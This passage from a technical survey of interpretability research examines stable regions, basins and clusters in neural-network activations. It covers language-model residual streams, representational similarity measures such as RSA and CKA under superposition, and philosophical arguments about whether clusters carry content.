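Another of their networks, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 different frequencies. For each frequency, the method found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the network's state travelled round. The approximation around these points predicted the frequencies very well, even though each point was unstable in two directions and the network never came near it. A cluster analysis of the recordings would therefore have missed these points.

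### Stable regions in language models

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token's position the model keeps an activation vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The vector passes through a fixed number of layers once, so it does not settle to an attractor, but there can still be stable regions. *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reported signs of them in GPT-2, and *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studied them in newer models.

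Janiak and colleagues take two prompts and record the activation vectors A and B at the last token after the first layer. They then run the model on the first prompt, replace A with a mixture of the two, and let the remaining layers finish. The distance between the altered and the normal output is

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖,

where F stands for the remaining layers, applied in the context of the first prompt, and α runs from 0 (only A) to 1 (only B) in 50 values. They plot d(α)/d(1), the share of the total change that has happened so far. If the output changed steadily, the plot would be a straight diagonal.

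In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the output for dissimilar prompts barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. One such pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" replacing "very". Similar prompts, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence with "dust" replacing "mist", gave nearly straight lines. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions and that similar prompts probably share one.

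The flat stretches are good evidence for the first conclusion. The evidence for the second is weaker, because dividing by d(1) hides the size of the total change. Two patterns in the same stable region should give outputs that are close together, but a straight line can appear whether the outputs differ a little or a lot.

It is also unclear how far the regions follow meaning. One "dissimilar" pair ends in "call her" and "call him", which are close in meaning, but the model predicts "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. In a larger set of prompts, the pairs with the gentlest curves always had the same last token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated, while the pairs with the steepest curves had different last tokens. After only one layer, the vector may mostly encode the last token.

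The results on size and training are more general. Janiak and colleagues tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The typical curve was steeper in larger models. Curves were nearly straight in models with random weights and became sharper during training, so these regions, unlike Kolen's clusters, are a product of learning. Maps of two-dimensional slices through activation space changed in the same way, from smooth gradients to distinct areas with sharp borders. They also saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

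### Regions and polytopes

Stable regions are much larger than polytopes, another kind of region that researchers have proposed as a unit of meaning. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that each ReLU unit is either on or off. Two such units divide a plane into up to four areas, one for each combination of on and off. With many units, the areas become high-dimensional shapes called polytopes, and their number grows exponentially. Each polytope has a spline code, a string of ones and zeros that records which units are on.

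Within a polytope, the network applies one fixed linear formula plus a constant, and its output can change a great deal if the formula is steep. In a stable region, the output is nearly constant, though the formula may change many times. Janiak and colleagues counted how many of the 4,864 gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign between the two prompts' activations. Typically hundreds or thousands did, although the output usually jumped only once.

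Black and colleagues proposed that groups of neighbouring polytopes carry meaning, since they did not expect single polytopes to. They clustered activations from an image classifier and GPT-2, and judged most clusters to have a single meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. Clustering the spline codes also gave meaningful groups. But they point out that a network that computes a reasonably smooth function will treat any sufficiently close patterns alike. Small clusters with one meaning are therefore not evidence of separate states.

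Their measurement of borders is more informative. Polytope borders were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class in the trained image classifier, but not in an untrained network. The difference was small, though it grew in later layers. They also found directions that kept one meaning across many polytopes, so their evidence supports feature directions as well as regions.

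### Basins between layers

More recently, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied how layers transform the space around an activation pattern in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew a circle through two activation patterns, keeping the vector length constant, then passed points on the circle through several layers and measured how quickly the output changed with the angle. The output changed slowly around each real pattern. Between two real patterns, it changed quickly over a stretch they call a velocity barrier. Artificial patterns with similar statistics mostly shared one slow region without a barrier.

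They also compared how much the layers change each vector's length. Real patterns usually grew moderately, while artificial ones often shrank. At the best layers, this difference separated the two kinds almost perfectly, even when the artificial patterns had the same mean and covariance as the real ones. PCA uses only the mean and covariance, so it would give both sets the same principal components and could not detect the difference the layers respond to.

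Finlayson and colleagues call the slow areas attracting basins, but slow movement means only that nearby patterns spread apart less there than elsewhere on the circle. It does not mean that they converge on a single point. Better evidence of correction is that artificial patterns gradually came to behave like real ones as they passed through more layers.

Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether the basins affect behaviour. In Llama, patterns from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins. Adding a fixed vector to an English pattern, a technique called steering, often makes the model continue in Chinese. The researchers instead adjusted the vector's strength for each token so that the pattern landed at the slowest point of the next basin. On web text, this raised the share of Chinese next tokens to 77.9 per cent, from 74.8 with the best fixed strength, and lowered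 the share of non-Chinese ones from 8.2 to 6.6 per cent, which suggests that the basins do affect behaviour. Choosing the strength that gave the best result for each token did better still (82.4 and 3.9 per cent), so the slowest point of a basin is not always the best target.

### Stable states with several contents

A single stable state can carry several contents at once. In Sussillo and Barak's memory network, each attractor is one activation pattern from which three independent signs can be decoded by three outputs, so the stable state uses superposed coding. With one attractor per combination of signs, there are soon too many for an analyst to list, as with clusters, but a network can have them all with few connections. For example, thirty separate units, each with two stable activity levels, have a stable pattern for every combination of thirty signs and need only one self-connection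 each.

Stability limits how much differences within a region can affect the output, and if the output were exactly the same throughout the region, they could not affect it at all. However, Janiak and colleagues measured the output at only one position, and later positions in a transformer can also use information from that position's intermediate layers. A difference that doesn't affect the next token might therefore still affect a later one.

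Superposition, in the narrow sense of more features than dimensions, may even require something like stable regions. A network that computes with overlapping feature directions must suppress the interference between them at each stage while letting real features through. It should therefore resist small disturbances, but least along feature directions. Heimersheim and Mendel suggested this explanation in 2024, though they later became somewhat less confident in their evidence that certain directions are especially sensitive.

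Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the prediction on six language models. They obtained candidate feature directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activation patterns in an early layer towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, until the response near the end of the model passed a threshold. The results roughly fit the equation

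(s₁/a₁)ᵖ + (s₂/a₂)ᵖ = 1,

where s₁ and s₂ are the parts of the push along the two directions, and a₁ and a₂ are the pushes needed along each one alone. If p is 2, the two directions are no more special than their mixtures. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger push, as error correction predicts.

For the directions from paired prompts, p was about 2.3 across models. For directions from SAEs, it was smaller but still above 2. Random directions and principal components both gave about 2, so by this test the principal components have no special role in the network's processing. Even 2.3 is only slightly different from 2. At that value, if two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture has to be only about 5 per cent larger than a push along one of them to have the same effect. One of the six models was Gemma-2-9B, so the exception that Janiak and colleagues noted may not apply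 to every Gemma model or every way of measuring.

However, adding plausible features together is not enough to produce a stable region. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activation patterns by adding up SAE directions. Small changes to a real pattern barely affect the model's output, but this was not true of the artificial patterns, even those that resembled real ones in another test of sensitivity. Either the SAE directions leave out part of what the model responds to, or the artificial sums combine features in ways that real text does not.

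## Comparing the arrangement of activations across networks

Sejnowski and Rosenberg found much the same cluster tree in three NETtalk networks with completely different weights. An arrangement of activations that recurs across separately trained networks is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, so researchers have looked for ways to measure how similar two arrangements are. They cannot compare the activation patterns unit by unit, because the fifth hidden unit of one network may have nothing in common with the fifth hidden unit of another, and the two hidden layers may differ in size.

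### Distances instead of units

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed a way to compare how two networks represent the same inputs. They measured the straight-line distance between the activation patterns for every pair of inputs in one network, did the same in the other, and correlated the two lists of distances. They wanted to answer the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who doubted that anyone could tell whether networks with different units represent their inputs in the same way.

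In this invented example, three networks with different numbers of hidden units receive the same three colour samples:

| | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1) | (0, 2, 0) | 2 |
| Orange | (4, 1) | (6, 8, 3) | 7 |
| Blue | (4, 5) | (10, 0, 11) | 4 |
| Distance from red to orange | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Distance from orange to blue | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Distance from red to blue | 5 | 15 | 2 |

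Every distance in Y is three times the corresponding distance in X, so the correlation is 1, even though the activity levels in X and Y look unrelated. In Z, red is closer to blue than to orange, and the correlation with X is −0.98.

Distances between patterns stay the same if the whole arrangement is shifted, rotated or reflected, and correlation removes differences in overall scale. The comparison is therefore unaffected by whether a feature has its own unit or is spread over several. In the earlier example, where "red" had the direction (1, 1) and "square" had (1, −1), the patterns for neither feature, "red" alone, "square" alone and both features form the corners of a square, as they would in a layer with one unit for each feature.

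However, a correlation of 1 between two sets of distances does not guarantee that the arrangements have the same shape, because correlation is also unaffected by adding a constant to every distance. For example, distances of 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with 13, 14 and 15, but the first set forms a right triangle and the second a nearly equilateral one.

### Colour networks with different inputs and sizes

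Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data gave the light intensity of each sample at 61 wavelengths. For the first experiment they kept 12 of these readings and coded them in different ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. One code used 12 decimal numbers, another wrote the readings as 96 binary digits, and another turned each reading into a smooth bump of activity over five units. The last code gave only the sample's position in the list, from 001 to 627, with no light measurements. The list was in order of colour, so the position carried some information about the correct colour category.

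Five networks with three hidden units were trained on each code. The distances between hidden activations correlated above 0.87 across networks trained on the same code from different starting weights. Correlations were above 0.8 across the codes based on light, while networks trained on list positions matched the others less well.

In the second experiment, they used all 61 readings and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.93. The correlation between the hidden layer and the input was only 0.23, so the networks had not just copied the arrangement of the input patterns. Networks trained on list positions also correlated with one another at 0.93, but with the networks trained on light readings at only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought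 shorter training was the most likely reason.

This is convincing evidence that the arrangement can persist when the starting weights and layer size change. The evidence about different "sense organs" is weaker because, before any training, the distances under the decimal and bump codes already had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the list positions arranged the samples very differently, and for them the match was poor in the second experiment.

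### Keeping categories apart and arranging them

A high correlation over all pairs can also arise just because both networks keep the same categories apart. To separate these possibilities, Townsend (2023) added two comparisons in *Representation in Neural Networks*. One uses only the average pattern of each category, which measures how the categories are arranged, and the other uses only distances between members of the same category.

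Townsend trained six groups of colour networks, each containing 105 to 120 networks. Three groups learned from the same 627 samples as before, and three from 1,269 samples with finer measurements. For each dataset, one group sorted the samples by hue, one by lightness and one by saturation. The smallest hidden layers had two or five units, and the largest had 25. Townsend also trained networks to recognise individual people in two sets of photographs, one with 10 people and one with 15. For each set, 20 networks had 80 hidden units and 105 had between 5 and 25.

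These are the average correlations between networks in the same group, with the smaller dataset before the slash:

| Networks | All patterns | Category averages | Within categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.92 / 0.97 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| Lightness | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.60 / 0.48 |
| Saturation | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.81 / 0.77 |
| Faces, 80 hidden units | 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.87 |
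| Faces, 5 to 25 hidden units | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.23 |

The colour networks separated the categories and also arranged the category averages in nearly the same way. Shared inputs alone do not explain this similarity, because networks trained on the same samples for different tasks had correlations of only 0.07 to 0.57. The similarity also held across datasets, with a correlation of 0.90 between how networks that distinguished five hues and networks that distinguished ten arranged the five hues they shared.

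Townsend then compared the category averages with the Munsell colour system, a standard chart of human colour judgements. The comparison spaced the hues evenly around a circle and placed the levels of lightness and saturation along lines. The correlations were between 0.89 and 0.97, although the training targets contained no information about which hues are neighbours. The light measurements probably contained at least some. The arrangement of category averages in the input already correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with the arrangement in the hidden layer.

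The small face networks' category averages, by contrast, had a correlation close to zero, so one network might place two people close together while another placed them far apart. This was true even though the networks recognised people accurately and their correlations over all patterns were high (0.83 and 0.74).

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. The smaller set has 80 photographs, which form 3,160 pairs, and 280 of them show the same person twice. Suppose that two networks each put all photographs of a person at a single point, and that the distances between different people vary independently in the two networks, with a standard deviation of 13 per cent of their mean. The correlation over all pairs would still be about 0.84, only because same-person distances are zero in both networks and the others are not. Laakso and Cottrell's high scores therefore did not prove that their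 networks arranged the colours alike. The category averages in Townsend's networks are better evidence of a similar arrangement.

It is unclear why the larger face networks matched so much better. One possibility is that a wide layer with random weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so the 80-unit networks might have had similar arrangements before training. A comparison with untrained networks could test this.

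The correlations within categories bear on whether a cluster is a single state. The colour networks arranged the members of each category somewhat consistently across networks, even though a network could sort colours by hue while treating all reds alike. Townsend takes this as a sign that the hidden layer carries information the output does not use. Some of that information may be left over from the input, since within-category distances in the input and hidden layers also correlated, at 0.37 to 0.61.

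### Corners and edges

Townsend also plotted the activation patterns of four colour networks with two or three hidden units. The points gathered at the corners and edges of the space, rather than in round clusters with typical members in the middle, and some neighbouring groups had little gap between them. The average of a category that lies along two edges can therefore fall where there are no patterns, as in the earlier example of "walks".

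The activation function probably explains part of this. A sigmoid function levels off at both ends, so any large positive or negative total input puts a unit near its maximum or minimum. When Townsend fed up to 100,000 random inputs to a trained network with sigmoid units, the resulting points covered the whole space but were denser near its boundaries. So a concentration of points in a corner doesn't by itself show that the network has a category there.

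### The same method in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they compare brains, because they cannot match one person's neurons with another's. Since the late 2000s, many have used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which works much like the method for colour networks. A researcher presents the same stimuli to two systems and, for each system, makes a table showing how much its responses to each pair of stimuli differ. The researcher then correlates the two tables. The difference may be the straight-line distance between two responses, or one minus their correlation. Researchers call the pattern of distances in each table a representational geometry.

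Townsend describes an experiment by Raizada and Connolly that shows how much information a geometry can hold. They took one person's unlabelled brain responses to eight categories of stimulus, tried every possible labelling, and chose the one that best matched the geometry of other people's responses. Across six people, this gave the correct label in 44 of 48 cases.

However, two systems can have the same geometry while responding to different properties of the stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained an image classifier normally on ten categories. They trained other classifiers on the same images with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These networks classified images perfectly with the pixel and were near chance without it. In one version, the researchers placed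 the pixels so that the distances between their positions mirrored the distances between categories in the normal network. On images with the pixel, that version's geometry matched the normal network's about as well as two normal networks match each other. The match was much worse when the pixel positions followed an unrelated arrangement.

The researchers obtained a similar result with recordings from macaque visual cortex. Networks that relied on a small added patch matched the monkeys' responses as well as a network that had learned to classify the natural images. In both experiments, though, they had deliberately copied the arrangement from the system they wanted to match, and such copying is unlikely to happen by accident.

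The final experiment by Dujmović and colleagues is more worrying because it required no such copying. They used a popular set of images in six categories and placed the pixels according to the hierarchy of those categories, so that pixels for animate things, for example, were closer to one another than to pixels for inanimate things. The resulting networks matched responses in human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did, while networks with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. Many real properties could follow such a hierarchy. Cats look more like dogs than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so a system that used only one of these properties might have much the same geometry as one that used another.

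The score can also change with the choice of stimuli. In another of their examples, one system compares objects by straight-line distance and the other by angle. The two systems' geometries match closely for a sample of birds and bicycles, in which objects that are far apart also differ in angle. They match poorly for dogs and aeroplanes from the same population, because distance and angle are no longer correlated.

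Most researchers want to know which properties of the stimulus a system uses, and a match in geometry does not show this. The pixel networks' match with the normal network disappeared when the pixel was removed. A defender of RSA could reply that a system's representation is nothing more than its geometry, so the pixel networks and the brain do represent the images alike. Geometry does matter for later processing. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the full set of distances captures the information available in any linear projection, provided noise is equal in all directions. But if representation is only geometry, as Dujmović and colleagues point out, two systems may represent the world alike for one set of stimuli and differently for another.

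Dujmović and colleagues recommend building geometries from explicit hypotheses, such as one in which only brightness matters, and testing which best fits the recordings. They do not reject RSA or show that hidden confounds explain any published result.

### The same features with different geometries

Superposition creates the opposite problem, in which two networks represent the same features but have different geometries. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how large the difference can be. They write an activation pattern as

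y = Az,

where z lists the values of n features, y lists the activity levels of m units, and each column of A is the direction of one feature. This is the weighted sum from the first section in matrix form, with m smaller than n under superposition.

They measure the similarity of two patterns by their dot product, which multiplies the activity levels unit by unit and adds up the results. For inputs i and j this gives

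yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA.

The Gram matrix G has a row and a column for every feature, and each entry is the dot product of two feature directions. If all directions are perpendicular and have length 1, G is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The similarity of two activation patterns then equals the similarity of their feature values. When directions overlap, some off-diagonal entries are not zero, and they change the similarities between activation patterns.

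To compare networks a and b, Liu and colleagues correlate these similarities over all pairs of inputs. They assume white covariance, which means that the features have equal variance and do not correlate with one another, and also that each feature averages zero. For one pair of inputs, the product of the two networks' similarities is zᵢᵀGₐzⱼzⱼᵀG_b zᵢ. Averaging over j turns zⱼzⱼᵀ into the identity matrix, and averaging over i then leaves Tr(GₐG_b), which is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in the two Gram matrices. With many inputs, the correlation therefore tends to

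Tr(GₐG_b) / √(Tr(Gₐ²) Tr(G_b²)).

This is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, each treated as a list of numbers. It depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the overlaps between them. Liu and colleagues show that linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) tends to the same value. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes CKA as the de facto standard measure in machine learning, so the result applies well beyond RSA.

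The effect already appears with three features in two units. Suppose one network places the three feature directions 120 degrees apart, so every overlap between different features is −½. A second network gives the first and third features opposite directions, with an overlap of −1, and makes the second feature perpendicular to both. Over the full 3×3 matrices of overlaps, the products sum to 4 and the squares sum to 4.5 and 5, so the score is 4/√22.5, or about 0.84. A cluster analysis would also give different results. If each input contains just one feature, the patterns in the first network are all equally far apart. In the second network, the pattern for the second feature is closer to each of the others (1.41) than they are to each other (2).

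With many features the score can fall much further. If the entries of A are random and independent in the two networks, the expected score is approximately

mσ⁴ / ((m + n − 2)σ⁴ + μ₄),

where σ² is the variance of the entries and μ₄ is the average of their fourth powers. The last term matters little in large networks, and leaving it out gives m/(m + n − 2). With 100 units and 1,000 features, the score is about 0.09, although both networks represent exactly the same features. In simulations with 1,000 features and 200 pairs of random matrices at each setting, the scores closely followed the predictions. The simulated features did not average zero, so the result does not depend strictly on that assumption.

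With 1,000 units and 1,000 features, there is room for every feature to have its own perpendicular direction, but the formula still gives a score of about 0.5 because random directions overlap even when they don't have to. A low score therefore shows only that the overlaps differ, and is not evidence of superposition.

These comparisons can give a higher similarity score to networks that share fewer features. Liu and colleagues simulated pairs of networks with 1,000 features each, of which the two networks shared between 70 and 100 per cent. Some pairs with partly different features scored higher than pairs with identical features, because they packed their features into more units. The calculation for random directions shows the same reversal. The expected score is about 0.14 for a 300-unit network and a 100-unit network that have the same 1,000 features, but about 0.16 for two 300-unit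 networks that share only 700 of their 1,000 features.

### Recovering the features before comparing them

If few enough features are active at once, an analyst may be able to recover them from the activations and compare the features instead. Liu and colleagues first tested this with networks that learned to compress 1,024 known features into fewer units and then reconstruct them. Networks trained from different starting weights learned different feature directions. As the number of units fell, linear regression predicted one network's activations from the other's less accurately, so similarity can fall even when the directions are learned rather than random. Predictions from the recovered features stayed nearly perfect until there were too few units to recover the features reliably.

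They then trained SAEs on the activation patterns alone, without access to the true features. The recovered features matched across networks much better than the activations did, and came close to the best possible result when there were enough units. However, these SAEs had dictionaries with exactly the right number of features and always activated as many features as were present, an advantage that no analyst of a real network has.

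To test real networks, Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from DINO and CLIP, two families of image models, on the 50,000 images of a standard test set. In most cases, SAE features from one layer predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's own activations did. This result is expected under superposition but is weak evidence for it. The researchers trained each pair of SAEs to reconstruct both layers from either one, so the features had learned to predict the other layer. The SAEs also had twice as many features as the layers had units, and they can capture non-linear relations that a linear regression on the activations would miss. Better predictions would therefore be unsurprising even if neither model used superposition. A fairer comparison would train each SAE on its own layer only and give the original activations an equally flexible predictor.

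### When high and low scores are informative

The score of 0.09 for identical features applies when the networks' feature directions are unrelated, so it need not conflict with the correlations of around 0.9 among the colour networks. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that networks with similar built-in tendencies may develop related directions, and that visual cortex has similar kinds of cells across individuals and species. Networks that learn the same task from the same samples are also likely to develop related directions.

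The features in the colour networks are also unlikely to have equal variance. If C is the covariance matrix of the features, the same derivation gives Tr(GₐCG_bC) in place of Tr(GₐG_b), so the features that vary most have the greatest effect on the score. In a network that sorts colours by hue, those are probably the few features that the task requires. Two such networks could have a nearly perfect score while arranging many of the features that vary less quite differently.

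A close match between geometries is therefore good evidence that two networks make the same main distinctions among the inputs tested, though they may rely on different properties of those inputs. A poor match is harder to interpret, because the same features in different directions can produce different distances and cluster trees. Before concluding that two networks represent different things, an analyst would need to recover their features and compare them directly.

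## Philosophical arguments about whether clusters carry content

A close match between how two networks arrange their hidden activations does not settle what either network represents. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could label one group of hidden activations "vowels", but the label leaves open whether that group stands for vowels within the network. Thornton explains that philosophers took an interest partly because cluster analyses seemed to link the symbols of older theories of mind to the activity of neural networks.

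These arguments rely on a distinction between a representation's content, which is what it is about, and its vehicle, which is the physical state that carries that content. *What the hell is a representation anyway* applies the distinction to current AI models. For example, whether a vision model can represent dogs or only fluffy-looking things is a question about content, while whether a single unit or a direction encodes them is a question about vehicles. In *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, O'Brien (1998) argued that neural networks had made vehicles a subject of study in their own right, and that few people had noticed.

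### Churchland's state-space semantics

In Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, an activation pattern gets its content from its position in activation space. Townsend describes an early version in which each axis stood for a property. In a colour space, for example, each axis might stand for a range of wavelengths, and a point's coordinates would give the amount of each.

Fodor and Lepore objected that a position on an axis has a meaning only if the axis already has one, and that Churchland had not explained how axes get their meanings. Churchland's theory also made it hard for two systems to share a content, because their axes would have to match, yet people with differently wired brains seem to share thoughts all the time. In Fodor and Lepore's example, a space with axes for "wet" and "potable" cannot represent the same contents as one with a third axis for "H₂O".

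In 1998 Churchland gave up the labelled axes and argued instead that a point's content depends on its position relative to the other contentful points and on its causal links to stable features of the environment. In this account, the most important points are prototypes, each the average of the patterns for one category. Churchland had illustrated prototypes with a network of Cottrell's that learned from 64 photographs of 11 people and 13 photographs without faces. It classified the sex of strangers in new photographs correctly about 80 per cent of the time. Churchland described its hidden layer as having a region for faces, divided into male and female regions with a prototype in each. A pattern halfway between the two prototypes represented a face of ambiguous gender.

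Townsend notes, however, that the hidden layer first learned to reproduce whole images, and that the researchers trained the connections from it to the output units for names and gender only afterwards. The gender labels therefore affected only the output weights, so the border between the male and female regions depends on those weights as well as on the positions of the points in activation space.

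To compare networks, Churchland imagined joining the prototypes with lines to form a solid. Two networks represent a domain alike if their solids have the same shape, however many units each network has. Townsend quotes a formula for this:

similarity = 1 − average of |d − d′| / (d + d′),

where d and d′ are the lengths of corresponding edges. The formula has a flaw, which the three colour networks in the previous section bring out. Network Y's distances are exactly three times network X's, and the formula gives the pair a similarity of 0.5. Network Z, which puts red closer to blue than to orange, scores 0.73 with X. Scaling the solids to the same size first would give X and Y a perfect score. Churchland in fact relied on Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances, which ignores overall scale.

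In 1999, Fodor and Lepore objected that it makes no sense to call two contents similar without saying what would make them the same. Shea replies that Churchland's theory does allow for identical contents in the limiting case of a perfect match, though such matches will be rare in practice.

The rarity is a problem because it makes each content depend on everything else the network has learned. Calvo Garzón objected in 2003 that a dog breeder and someone who has never owned a dog can both think about dogs, even though their experience has probably given them different arrangements. Townsend answers that an analyst can compare only the prototypes, so the two networks need not have seen the same samples. This makes the comparison easier, but the breeder's prototypes may also be arranged differently from the other person's.

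### Shea's argument for clusters

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argued that this dispute had gone wrong because nobody had said clearly what the vehicles were. Shea's thesis develops the argument at greater length and sets four requirements for a description of them:

1. It does not depend on particular weights or activation patterns.
2. It captures something about how the network performs its task.
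3. Different networks trained on the same task can share it.
4. It helps to explain how a network gives correct answers for inputs outside its training set.

Single hidden units are poor candidates for carrying content by these standards. A hidden unit typically responds to a mixed collection of inputs, so its content would be a long list of alternatives and would rarely match the content of any unit in another network. Since some inputs will activate any unit, every unit in an untrained network would also have content, which Shea regards as absurd.

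Shea proposes instead that the vehicles are clusters. To find them, the analyst runs the training samples through the trained network, discards those it gets wrong, and groups the hidden patterns for the rest. Shea's argument that these clusters have content starts from the fourth requirement. Networks often classify new samples correctly, and in several published cases the hidden patterns for such samples fell into existing clusters, so the network was treating the new samples as it had treated some of the old ones. Since their input codes were different, Shea concludes that the network must treat them alike because they share some property that matters for the task, and that the cluster represents this property.

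A network's failures can have the same kind of explanation. Shea retells a well-known story, which the researchers involved never published, about a network that learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks. All the original tank photographs had been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon. The network failed on a new batch because it had learned to detect that difference instead of the tanks.

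On Shea's definition, a cluster represents that the present sample has a certain property. The property must be common to the samples in the cluster, distinguish them from samples in other clusters, and be relevant, causally or by definition, to whatever the output units represent. The relevance requirement is meant to exclude artificial properties. If a cluster contains only red samples, for example, they all have the property of being red, blue, green or yellow, but Shea denies that a property like this can play a part in a causal law. The definition presupposes an account of which properties are natural enough to count, which Shea leaves to metaphysics. It also assumes that the output units already have contents, which in a trained network come from the intentions of the person who built it.

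This definition allows for error, as a theory of representation must. If a new consonant sample falls into the vowel cluster, the hidden layer has misrepresented it. The network's final answer will usually be wrong too, but a second mistake could correct it by chance.

Success on new inputs is good evidence that the hidden layer tracks some relevant property, but weaker evidence that it does so through clusters. In the earlier example, an output unit switches on when a hidden unit's activity passes 5, and activity levels are spread evenly from 0 to 10. A new input that produces a level of 7.3 will get the right answer because its level is close to those of other inputs that do, even though the levels form no clusters.

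Shea's use of NETtalk, one of his main examples, also needs qualifying. Shea describes the network as having one output unit per sound, so that only the hidden layer distinguishes vowels from consonants. This is true of Rosenberg's later version, but the original output code already marked most of that distinction. Both analyses also clustered averages, whereas Shea's theory needs the patterns for individual inputs to cluster, because the network represents individual inputs as vowels. Elman's tree of more than 27,000 separate patterns is better evidence on this point.

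### The modest version: adding cluster centres

Shea offers two versions of the theory. In the modest version, the basic vehicles are the activation vectors at the cluster centres. Any other pattern is a combination of these basis vectors and gets its content from them.

For example, a layer with two units might have a cluster around x = (3, 1) for red samples and another around y = (1, 3) for square samples. If a red square produces the pattern x + y = (4, 4), the pattern's content is that the sample is red and square. Even if many red squares formed a third cluster at (4, 4), Shea would not count it as another basic vehicle, because the first two already account for it.

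This is superposed coding, since a single pattern carries both contents. It can also explain a kind of success that Shea's argument from new inputs doesn't cover. A network that has never been given a red square might still respond to one correctly, even though the pattern it produces for the red square lies outside every existing cluster.

Shea makes only modest claims about such sums. Critics of neural networks, notably Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, had argued that thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that Ann is tall and that Bob is kind can also think that Bob is tall, which suggests that thoughts have parts that can be recombined. Shea's clusters have no such parts. Each represents a complete claim about the current sample, and adding two clusters can at most join their claims with "and". Some sums may lie outside the activation space, or no input may be able to produce them.

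Shea suggests using PCA to find the basic vehicles, hoping that each component will correspond to one of them. This fails even in the red squares example. With equal numbers of samples at (3, 1), (1, 3) and (4, 4), the principal components run along (1, 1) and (1, −1), not along the x or y axis. The (1, 1) component separates red squares from samples with only one of the two properties, and the (1, −1) component separates samples that are only red from those that are only square. Shea warns that many sets of directions can describe the same points, and recommends checking that most components pass through regions that clusters occupy.

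That check creates a difficulty of its own. Shea expects it to be unusual for a basic vehicle never to appear alone, but for many attributes it is the normal case. In the six-point example from the first section, the clusters have these centres:

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | (1.5, 1) | (1, 4) |
| Verb | (10, 2) | (8, 5) |

No cluster stands for "plural" alone, because every plural word is also a noun or a verb. Plural words are offset from the corresponding singular centre by (−0.5, 3) for nouns and (−2, 3) for verbs. These offsets are similar, so the layer has something close to a direction for grammatical number, but an analyst who looked only for cluster centres would miss it.

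The modest version also doesn't determine which contents a pattern carries when there are more clusters than units. Suppose a two-unit layer has clusters centred at (4, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 3), with unrelated contents. The pattern (3, 3) could be the third centre by itself, or the sum of three quarters of each of the other two. Sparse autoencoders handle the same ambiguity by favouring descriptions with few active directions, but Shea gives no comparable rule. As it stands, the modest version accommodates superposed coding but not superposition in the narrow sense.

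It does at least make a testable prediction. Shea proposes removing one cluster's direction from every hidden pattern and observing how the network's behaviour changes. If the cluster stands for "docile", the network should now treat a hairy, docile pet just like a hairy pet. Elman's work on grammatical number lacked a test of this kind. When directions overlap, however, removing one also damages other contents. Removing the component along x = (3, 1) reduces the reading of y = (1, 3) by 36 per cent, so a change in how the network treats squares would not show that x had anything to do with shape.

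### The radical version: clusters as types

In the radical version, all patterns within a cluster count as the same state. Shea compares this to a computer that treats every voltage between 0 and 1.4 as a 0 and every higher voltage as a 1. On this view, we can describe the network without specifying exact activation patterns, just as we can fully describe the computer's program without specifying exact voltages.

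Shea concedes that the comparison fails when later layers respond to differences within a cluster. The theory then needs several levels, with smaller clusters inside larger ones. A pattern can belong to a small cluster for dogs and a larger one for mammals, and so carry both contents. Black and colleagues similarly allow, about their own clusters, that a small region can have one meaning at one level of description, and that this meaning may be a combination of features.

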